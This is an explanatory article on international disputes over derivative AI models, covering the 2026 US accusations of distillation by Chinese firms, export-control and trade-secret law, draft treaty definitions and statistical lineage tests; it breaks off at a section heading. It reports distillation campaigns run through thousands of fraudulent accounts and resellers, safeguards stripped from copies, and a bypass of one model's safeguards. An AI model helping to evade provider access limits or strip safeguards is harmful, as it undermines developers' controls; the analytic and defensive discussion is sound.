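# Adjudicating disputes between states over derivatives of controlled AI models

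## What these disputes are about

A dispute over a derivative AI model arises when one state accuses another of holding a model that descends from one the first state controls, or of letting its companies release such a model. The accusing state has to show that the second model came from the first, that some rule forbade this, and that the other state is responsible even if a private company did the work. No international court or tribunal is known to have ruled on such a case. The closest real dispute is between the United States and China, whose governments have argued through most of 2026 about whether Chinese companies built their models using the outputs of American models. Lawyers otherwise have to reason from older fields, such as trade and arms control, and from treaties that exist only as drafts.

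### How one model comes from another

A language model is a long list of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without asking the developer. A copy is also portable. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a few portable drives.

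K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Most leading American models are closed-weight, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells customers access to send questions and get answers. Here, a controlled model is one whose weights or outputs a state or treaty forbids others to obtain or use without permission. A derivative is a model made from another model, either by changing its weights or by training on its outputs.

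The crudest way to obtain a controlled model is to steal the file containing its weights. An employee or intruder copies the file, and the copy matches the original number for number. The thief can disguise the copy, for instance by reordering the model's internal units without changing its answers, but an examiner with both files can usually undo the reordering and find the match.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights, normally on a much smaller set of examples, to give the model a new skill or manner. It changes many of the weights, most of them only slightly. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, and their weights at matching positions are unrelated. A close match across billions of positions is therefore very hard to explain except by descent, though long retraining weakens the match. Merging combines two or more models of the same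 design, in the simplest version by averaging their weights. If one model has 0.8 at some position and the other has 0.2, an equal merge has 0.5. Merging takes no training and very little computing power. Each original model leaves a trace in the merged weights, and the smaller its share, the fainter the trace.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, without copying any weights. The distiller sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The new model can have a different size and design, and comparing the two sets of weights will normally show no connection. Only behaviour carries over, including turns of phrase, ways of laying out a solution, and characteristic mistakes. The new model sometimes even gives the other model's name when a user asks what it is. Shared behaviour is weaker evidence than matching weights,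 because AI-written text is now all over the web and a developer's model can pick up another model's habits without the developer ever having queried it. The best record of distillation is often in the logs of the company whose model answered the questions.

A model can take its weights from one model and learn its behaviour from another. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a second OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. An examiner who looked only at the finished model's weights would trace them to Alibaba and find no sign of OpenAI. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

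### The American accusations of 2026

The American charges are about distillation, and companies made them before the government did. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs. Google also made a disclosure that month.

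*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published on 23 February 2026, reports over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, about one percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If Anthropic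 read its logs correctly, this is good evidence that somebody was collecting outputs on purpose, but weaker evidence of how much those outputs contributed to the finished models.

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum on "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios acknowledged that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but warned that distillers can strip out the safeguards. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and to explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.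 The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

In June Anthropic added Alibaba to its list. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee put the count at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September the figure was more than 151 million exchanges from May through July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The two periods overlap, so a court would want to know whether the traffic jumped in the summer or Anthropic later traced many more accounts to Alibaba.

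On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, for Kimi K3, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. As Chow noted, he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and jokingly congratulated his company on training a frontier model in 15 days (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A late round of fine-tuning on another model's answers takes far less time than training a model of that size from scratch, which nobody does in two weeks. AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates left enough time for such fine-tuning.

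The fullest American statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, advisory AA26-251A, which the US signals intelligence agency (NSA), cybersecurity agency (CISA) and federal police (FBI) issued on 8 September 2026. It alleges that six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of how these companies develop AI rather than a supplement. It also describes what each company allegedly took.

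| Company (models said to have benefited) | Period alleged | American models alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | late 2024 to mid-2025 | twelve, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, Kimi K3) | since mid-2025 | eighteen, among them Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and GPT-oss-20b |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | late 2025 | several Claude models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | late 2025 | several Claude and Gemini models |
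| StepFun (Step 4) | late 2025 to early 2026 | several Claude models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

The agencies also described the routes: the companies' own connections to the American services, cloud providers, middlemen who mask a customer's identity, and a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations. They added that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of the data it got by distillation. They advised American companies to watch for abnormal accounts, to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share what they know with each other.

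This is far more specific than anything the government had published before, so its claims can be checked, and some look questionable. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly distilled them and long after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. GPT-oss-20b, which is on Moonshot's list, is an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs a false account to query it. Neither point affects the main charge, but a lawyer for the other side would raise them first.

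The agencies wrote that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government ordered them.

The dispute has continued since then without a ruling. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that, as of mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over distillation. Foreign parties on this Commerce Department list need a licence to receive US-controlled items. In November the United States tightened access to chips instead. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten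 Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

### China's answer

China's commerce ministry gave its fullest reply on 9 September, the day after the advisory. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry offered talks, but promised retaliation if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the reply.

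Few dispute that distillation is normal practice. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and says that leading laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The three American agencies also accept that it has proper uses. The disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric on either side suggests, and concerns whether false accounts, evasion of access limits and sheer volume make distillation wrongful. The ministry's spokesperson did not respond on the false accounts in Xinhua's report.

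The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported, and in September it added that some of them have disclosed this themselves. This only partly supports a charge of hypocrisy, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. It does weaken the claim that distillation is theft in itself. American developers are also in a poor position to complain about unlicensed training data because, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out, artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for using it.

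The legal objection matters most for a case between states. Distillation is not illegal, according to the Reuters review in AsiaOne, and several AI experts who answered Kratsios in July said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A customer who breaks Anthropic's terms of service breaches a contract, but China is not a customer. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no commitments.

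There is some public evidence for the accusations that have been called "groundless", but it is weaker than the accusers' confidence suggests. Just Security's article, whose author favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory, and that the debate had relied on disclosures by the companies targeted. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The same review found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general, including a policy package that eight agencies published in January, but none that instruct companies to distil American models.

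### An invented case

The real dispute involves too many companies, models and charges to trace one claim from accusation to remedy, so the case below is a simpler, invented one.

Alpha, a firm in State A, has built a closed-weight model, M. State A controls M, which means nobody may obtain its weights or use its outputs without permission. Five months after Alpha launches M, Beta, a firm in State B, releases an open-weight model, N. Beta is a private company, but State B holds a minority stake in it through an investor. Alpha searches its logs and finds 12 million exchanges with M from 20,000 false accounts. A lineage test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another, flags N as a derivative of M. State A accuses State B. If the matter reaches a court or other body, State A will be the claimant (the party that brings the case) and State B the respondent (the party that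 answers it).

The invented numbers, at about 600 exchanges per account, are close to the ones Anthropic published in February. State A's position is easier than Kratsios's was in two ways. Five months is long enough that Beta cannot object to the timing, as Xian jokingly did, and because N is open-weight, Alpha can download it and compare it with M in private. But the logs suggest distillation, and if that is all that happened, comparing the weights may well find nothing. The logs show that someone queried M on a large scale, but the records of what Beta's engineers put into N's training data are held by Beta, in State B.

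## Identifying the rule that was broken

State A has to name a rule that binds State B. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility: a state commits an international wrong when conduct that counts as its own breaches an obligation it owes under international law at the time. Breaking State A's statutes or Alpha's terms of service is not enough.

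### Export controls on weights

An export control is a national law that bars anyone from sending a listed item abroad without a licence. It fails the test because it is national law, but the American attempt to control weights is worth examining closely because its drafters had to decide when a modified model still counts as the original.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Exporters needed a licence to export the weights to any destination, and the bureau would normally refuse one for destinations outside a list of 18 allies and partners.

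The operation count was a running total. If a firm trained a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, the total was 1.1 × 10^26, so the fine-tuned weights needed a licence although the original ones did not. Collecting and preparing training data did not count. Open weights were exempt, and so were retrained open weights if the retraining used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

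Weights trained abroad were harder to reach. The bureau used a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology. For weights it worked in steps:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip using American software or equipment. An older foreign direct product rule already puts that chip under US jurisdiction.
2. A firm installs the chip in a data centre in State B. The bureau treated the data centre as a plant and the chip as a "major component" of it.
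3. The firm trains a model there. Its weights are now the product of a plant with a US-controlled component.
4. If the weights also meet the definition in 4E091, moving them to any other country takes a US licence.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces a note in the rule that kept such weights under control after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). The bureau added that the weights would stay controlled even if this later work was done on uncontrolled chips.

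Even if fully in force, the rule would not have covered N. Beta published N's weights, so 4E091 does not apply to them. The 12 million answers from M are training data, so collecting them does not add to N's operation count. The bureau also chose not to add restrictions on access through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends questions to a model. The drafters were worried about weight files leaving the country, but distillers can work from a model's answers without its weight file.

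The rule never took practical effect either. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Commerce sent the White House a rescission rule for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the old rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removed 4E091 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The United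 States now has detailed controls on the chips used to train models but no control-list entry written for model weights.

Commerce can still write to a single company and require a licence. It did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, after reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on its models' hacking abilities. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to let any foreign person use them, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

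Commerce relied on its powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licences where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown doubted that either power extends that far. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill now in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

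The dates make an export-control claim over Fable 5 very hard to support. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that no export control covered access to the model before 12 June. The model was then switched off, and Commerce ended the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). If Moonshot did distil Fable 5, it probably broke Anthropic's terms of service without evading any licence requirement. The dates also weaken the Moonshot employee's joke about training a model in 15 days, because customers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown and 1 July was apparently the day it came back.

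These rules and letters impose duties on exporters, not on China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for export-control lists, puts no duty on China either, because China is not a member and the 42 members apply the lists at their own discretion.

### Trade secrets and terms of service

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, binds states, including China and the United States. Article 39 requires members to protect information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people who work with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. Members must enable the holder to stop others from acquiring or using the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach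 of contract and breach of confidence as examples, and extends the ban to third parties who knew of such practices or were grossly negligent in not knowing.

The weights of a closed model meet all three conditions if the developer guards them properly. It is much harder to show that outputs do, because Alpha sends them to paying customers, who can usually publish them straight away. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which favours sanctions, concedes that whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets is a "novel question".

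State A's best argument is that Article 39 protects information "as a body", so 12 million answers may be secret together even if none of them is secret alone. A US appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where a hacker had used a program to pull more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website. The court held that, although each quote was public, taking enough of them could amount to misappropriating the database behind them. But Compulife's quotes were the contents of its database, whereas nobody can reassemble M's weights from its answers. Beta gets a model that behaves like M, and would call this reverse engineering, which US and EU trade-secret law generally allow. That defence looks weaker if Beta needed 20,000 false accounts to get the answers. State A's case would also be stronger if Beta had extracted something that Alpha hides even from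 paying customers, such as the full reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Even if State A wins that argument, it has not shown that State B did anything wrong, because Article 39 requires State B to give Alpha a legal way to stop Beta. State B breaches it by having no such law, or perhaps by having one that its courts will not apply. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law already forbids obtaining trade secrets by theft, fraud or electronic intrusion, so an American complaint would have to be about how Chinese courts and agencies apply it. In its January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China also promised that its law would treat electronic intrusion, and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy, as misappropriation. Alpha should probably sue Beta in State B first, since a refusal by the courts there would be State A's best evidence of a breach.

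Terms of service matter less here than the public argument suggests. Alpha may have a contract claim against Beta, or only against a reseller if Beta never opened an account, but it has none against State B or the people who later downloaded N. A contract cannot make information secret if everyone may see it, but the terms do help with Article 39. The article's footnote lists breach of contract as a dishonest practice, and a ban on training competing models is some evidence that Alpha tried to protect what it was selling.

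### Economic espionage

If State B's own intelligence service had broken into Alpha's servers and copied M, State B would not necessarily have violated international law. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and most states do it. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the way a state carries it out can be. For example, damaging the servers while breaking in could violate State A's sovereignty.

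The United States has long argued that stealing business secrets to help one's own companies is different from stealing state secrets. China accepted a version of this in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 leaders endorsed similar language that November. There is probably no legal ban on such theft yet, although someone who thinks one is emerging can point to these statements. Custom becomes law only when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and governments worded these texts as political commitments. When the United States has accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge, it has mostly relied on its own criminal law and on sanctions.

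Even as a political standard, the pledge fits this dispute badly. It covers theft, and the two governments disagree about whether buying answers through false accounts is theft. It also covers governments that carry out or knowingly support the theft, but in September the American agencies claimed only that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns. The pledge would fit much better if an intelligence service had stolen a weight file and given it to Beta.

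### Defining a derivative in a treaty

A future treaty could create the missing obligation. Its drafters would have to define "derivative," and the obvious definitions lead to different results. The table applies four of them to M.

| A model is a derivative of M if... | Stolen copy | Fine-tune | Distilled model | Model distilled from a distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its weights are M's, or altered versions of M's | Yes | Yes | No | No |
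| most of the training compute behind its weights went into M | Yes | Yes, unless the retraining was very long | No | No |
| its developer trained it on M's outputs | No | Only if the new examples came from M | Yes | Only if the clause follows the chain |
| it performs about as well as M | Yes | Usually | If the distillation worked well | If enough skill survives both rounds |

The simplest test is whether the weights were altered, which is also the easiest to prove, but this test does not cover the conduct that the United States complained about in 2026.

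Compute thresholds barely capture distillation, although they look objective and regulators like them. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The EU's AI Act, unlike the American rule, counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but even this adds little. Suppose M's 12 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, and each token took 4 × 10^11 operations, a plausible figure for a large model. Generating all of them took about 10^22 operations, which is one ten-thousandth of the 10^26 in the American threshold. Distillation saved Beta research and experiments, which compute thresholds don't measure.

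A capability test covers all four cases if the models are capable enough. But it also covers a rival model trained independently, so it limits how strong models may be, regardless of descent. It works better as an exemption, as the American drafters used it in 4E091, because there is little point in controlling a descendant of M that is weaker than what anyone can already download.

The remaining category is use of outputs, where second-generation models are the hard case. Suppose Gamma, a firm in a third country, downloads N and distils it into a new model. Gamma has never dealt with Alpha, and N's licence may allow what it did. If the clause covers every later generation, Gamma's model is a derivative, and so is any model later distilled from it. Most new models would eventually count, because traces of M's answers would reach them through the web. If the clause covers only the first generation,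 Beta can avoid it by having a subsidiary distil N into a second model and releasing that one instead.

Whether a derivative is covered should probably depend on what its developer knew, as the footnote to Article 39 provides for trade secrets. A workable clause might cover any model whose developer started from the controlled model's weights, or trained on outputs that it knew, or had good reason to know, someone had taken without permission. Gamma would be safe if it downloaded N before State A made its accusation public, but at risk if it did so afterwards. Beta's subsidiary would be at risk from the start. However, State A would have to prove what a foreign company knew, which is harder than comparing two files.

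If the clause said only "No party shall make derivatives", it would not cover a private company like Beta. The parties would also have to promise to prevent anyone on their territory from making derivatives, and to act when another party reports such work. Bills in the US Congress that define a "model extraction attack" could supply wording, but they would not bind other states. A treaty would normally apply only to conduct after it enters into force, so it would come too late for a claim over how Beta made N.

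### The charge of double standards

Any such clause would face the objection that American laboratories trained their own models on text scraped from websites without asking. Just Security acknowledges that this may have violated the sites' terms of service, and quotes Elon Musk calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". It replies that the distillers used fraudulent accounts, that they work in an adversary nation with links to its military, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts.

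The point about fraud is the strongest of these, because it separates what the distillers did from reading a public web page. The military links may justify sanctions as policy, but they do not affect whether the copying was lawful. Authors' access to American courts is a fair point only if Alpha can get a comparable hearing in State B, which brings the argument back to Article 39.

The objection would probably fail as a defence in court. International law has no settled rule that a claimant must have clean hands, and in 2023 the International Court of Justice rejected that defence when the United States raised it against Iran. The objection matters more in treaty negotiations. If training on M's answers is wrongful because it ignores the seller's terms of service, then every website whose terms forbade scraping has the same complaint, and many of the companies facing it would be American.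 A clause limited to false accounts and the evasion of access limits would avoid most of that problem, but it would not cover a distiller that signed up under its own name and paid.

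## Gathering evidence that one model descends from another

State A has to show that N came from M whichever rule it relies on, and its evidence depends on what it can examine. Alpha has both models' weights and its own training records and logs, but not Beta's training data.

Most of the tests below produce a p-value, which is how often a match at least this close would turn up between unrelated models. An examiner who flags every pair with a p-value of 0.01 or less accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent. The probability that Beta copied M also depends on the other evidence, so a p-value of 0.01 does not make copying 99 percent likely. The rules on proof govern how to get from the p-value to that probability.

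### Comparing two sets of weights

The weights give the firmest results, at least for copies and fine-tunes. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, started from the null hypothesis (the assumption a test tries to refute) that the two models began training from separate random numbers. Their basic test works like this:

1. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, and reordering them does not change the model's answers.
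2. M's training began from random numbers, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. A copy of M with its units shuffled is therefore a model that the same training could just as easily have produced. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.
3. The examiner makes 99 shuffled copies and measures how similar N is to each of them and to the real M.
4. If N is unrelated to M, the real M is just one of 100 equals and has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest. If N descends from M, the real M matches N unit for unit and the shuffled copies do not.

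The p-value is exact because it comes from counting and requires no assumption about what either model trained on. The second step involves only M, so Alpha must vouch for its own training but does not need to trust anything Beta says.

With 99 copies the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also used a faster calculation, which pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, but if one is a fine-tune of the other, each of the thousands of units pairs with the unit in the same position.

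The researchers tried these tests on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related according to the models' documentation. The faster test detected all 69, with p-values around or below 10^-308, close to the smallest number a computer normally stores. The p-values of unrelated pairs were distributed as chance predicts. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and these tested as unrelated.

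A second version of the test first matches up the units of the two models, so it still works if someone has reordered them or if the designs differ. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs behaved like valid p-values, and it also flagged every related pair. It can also compare individual layers, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

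The main problem for State A is that these tests count a distilled model as unrelated, and Beta will present that result as proof of innocence. A positive result also would not show which model descends from the other, since the weights match just as well if M descends from N, or if both firms started from the same open-weight model. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B, but establishing which came first requires release dates or training records.

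### The Pangu and Solar disputes

Without a proper null hypothesis, similarity scores are easy to misread, as two public accusations showed.

On 4 July 2025 someone using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to Zhang (2025), the author reported a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control which earlier words a model draws on. The author had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab added that it had followed the relevant standards in referring to other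 firms' open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy remained, according to The Decoder.

The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it is weak evidence about the weights. The correlation of 0.927 between two distributions is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score, and because Pangu has 72 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 14 billion, nobody can simply compare them position by position. Huawei's denial was no more informative, since it rested only on the company's word.

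The South Korean company Upstage gave a much better answer six months later. On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the start-up Psionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko found 96.8 percent similarity in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters. The accusation came as the government was about to eliminate one of five teams, including Upstage, from a programme for models that Korean firms had built from scratch, according to Digital Today.

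LayerNorm parameters are poor evidence that one model descends from another. Developers normally set these scaling factors to 1 at the start of training, so they can be similar in two models even if the models are unrelated. If the 96.8 percent was a cosine similarity, the usual measure, two unrelated lists of numbers with the same average and a standard deviation of about 18 percent of that average would reach it. The null hypothesis that the two models started from separate random values does not apply to parameters that all start at the same value.

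Upstage held a public session the day after the accusation. According to KoreaTechDesk, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs, experimental data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Upstage admitted to reusing open-source code for running the model and corrected the licence notice. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that the dispute ended with an official apology and that the industry called for a scientific verification system.

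Checkpoints are strong evidence because a model trained from random weights has early checkpoints that can barely form a sentence, and faking a consistent series of them would take a lot of work. Beta could likewise answer a claim that it copied weights by producing its checkpoints. They would help it much less against a charge of distillation, and to answer that it would have to open its training data.

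### Questioning the suspect model

If Beta had kept N's weights and sold only access, Alpha would have to rely on N's outputs. Comparing two models' outputs directly is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its outputs than some independently trained models did.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler trace. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows through.) Models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and unique to one training run. Alpha can measure how well N predicts thousands of passages from M's training data and check whether N does better on the later ones. An unrelated model would show this pattern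 only by chance, so the test's p-value is exact too.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was about 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. The pattern is weak, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries, totalling 100,000 to 5 million tokens in these experiments. The test also indicated, with a p-value of 10^-60, that one Pythia model had trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation.

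When the researchers had only text from the suspect model and could not choose the questions it was asked, a method that uses little compute needed several hundred thousand tokens. A second method, which repeats the last part of the original model's training on reshuffled data, uses more compute but needed only a few hundred tokens. They tested the second method mostly on very small models.

This test can show which model descends from the other, which comparing weights cannot. If Beta finished N before Alpha shuffled M's data, N cannot contain a trace of that shuffle. But Alpha would have to disclose at least part of its training data in its shuffled order, and developers are reluctant to disclose training data while authors are suing them over it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the order of the Wikipedia articles. The derivatives they tested had inherited the original's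 weights, so it is unclear whether the trace would survive distillation.

### Testing for distillation

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for distillation that measures how much better a suspect model predicts another model's answers than an earlier model from the suspect's family does. In an invented example, N's average error on M's answers is 1.2 per token, against 1.6 for Beta's previous model, an improvement of 0.4. On a third model's answers the improvement is only 0.1, so the margin between M and the third model is 0.3. The examiner then checks whether this margin exceeds a threshold set using models whose history is known.

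The researchers distilled three teachers, with 8, 70 and 120 billion parameters, into small models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and kept the 19 students that had improved. Given four candidates, the method picked the right teacher for all 19. Deciding whether distillation had happened at all was harder. The stricter test for this detected distillation in 13 of the 19, including all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning but only one of the seven students of the teacher that does not. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in none of the 19 cases, but in five of 19 when they had set the threshold without any examples from the true teacher. State A would also lack such examples unless Alpha first distilled M into some students of its own, which it could do.

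The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from it. When the method had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, it did not identify the teacher of any of the seven. This limitation affects outsiders most, because many developers hide their models' reasoning. Alpha has M's full reasoning, but if Beta never saw it, N may not have learned much that the test can detect.

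The method's sensitivity also weakens State A's case. In one experiment, it could identify the teacher after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers. A positive result might therefore mean that Beta built N on 12 million answers from M, or that a few of M's answers had slipped into its data. Beta would also point out that one of the researchers works for OpenAI, which helped to fund the project.

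In a conference poster, *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) tested for distillation using shadow models, which an examiner trains to learn how distilled and independent models behave. They trained 50 shadow models of 3 billion parameters on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and another 50 on reference answers from other sources. Then they measured how closely each suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and compared its score with those of both groups. The test correctly identified every suspect as distilled or independent.

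With 50 innocent shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, and the estimated false positive rate is also about 2 percent. Lowering the minimum p-value to 0.1 percent would take 999 shadow models, which is expensive if each has to resemble a frontier model. The test also relies on the owner's logs containing questions that the suspect trained on, and on the suspect having trained in the same way as the shadows. A bigger worry is that the innocent models learned from reference answers rather than from another model's reasoning. Beta could say that N learned from a different teacher, and this experiment doesn't show that the test could distinguish that from learning from the owner's model.

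### Marks planted in advance

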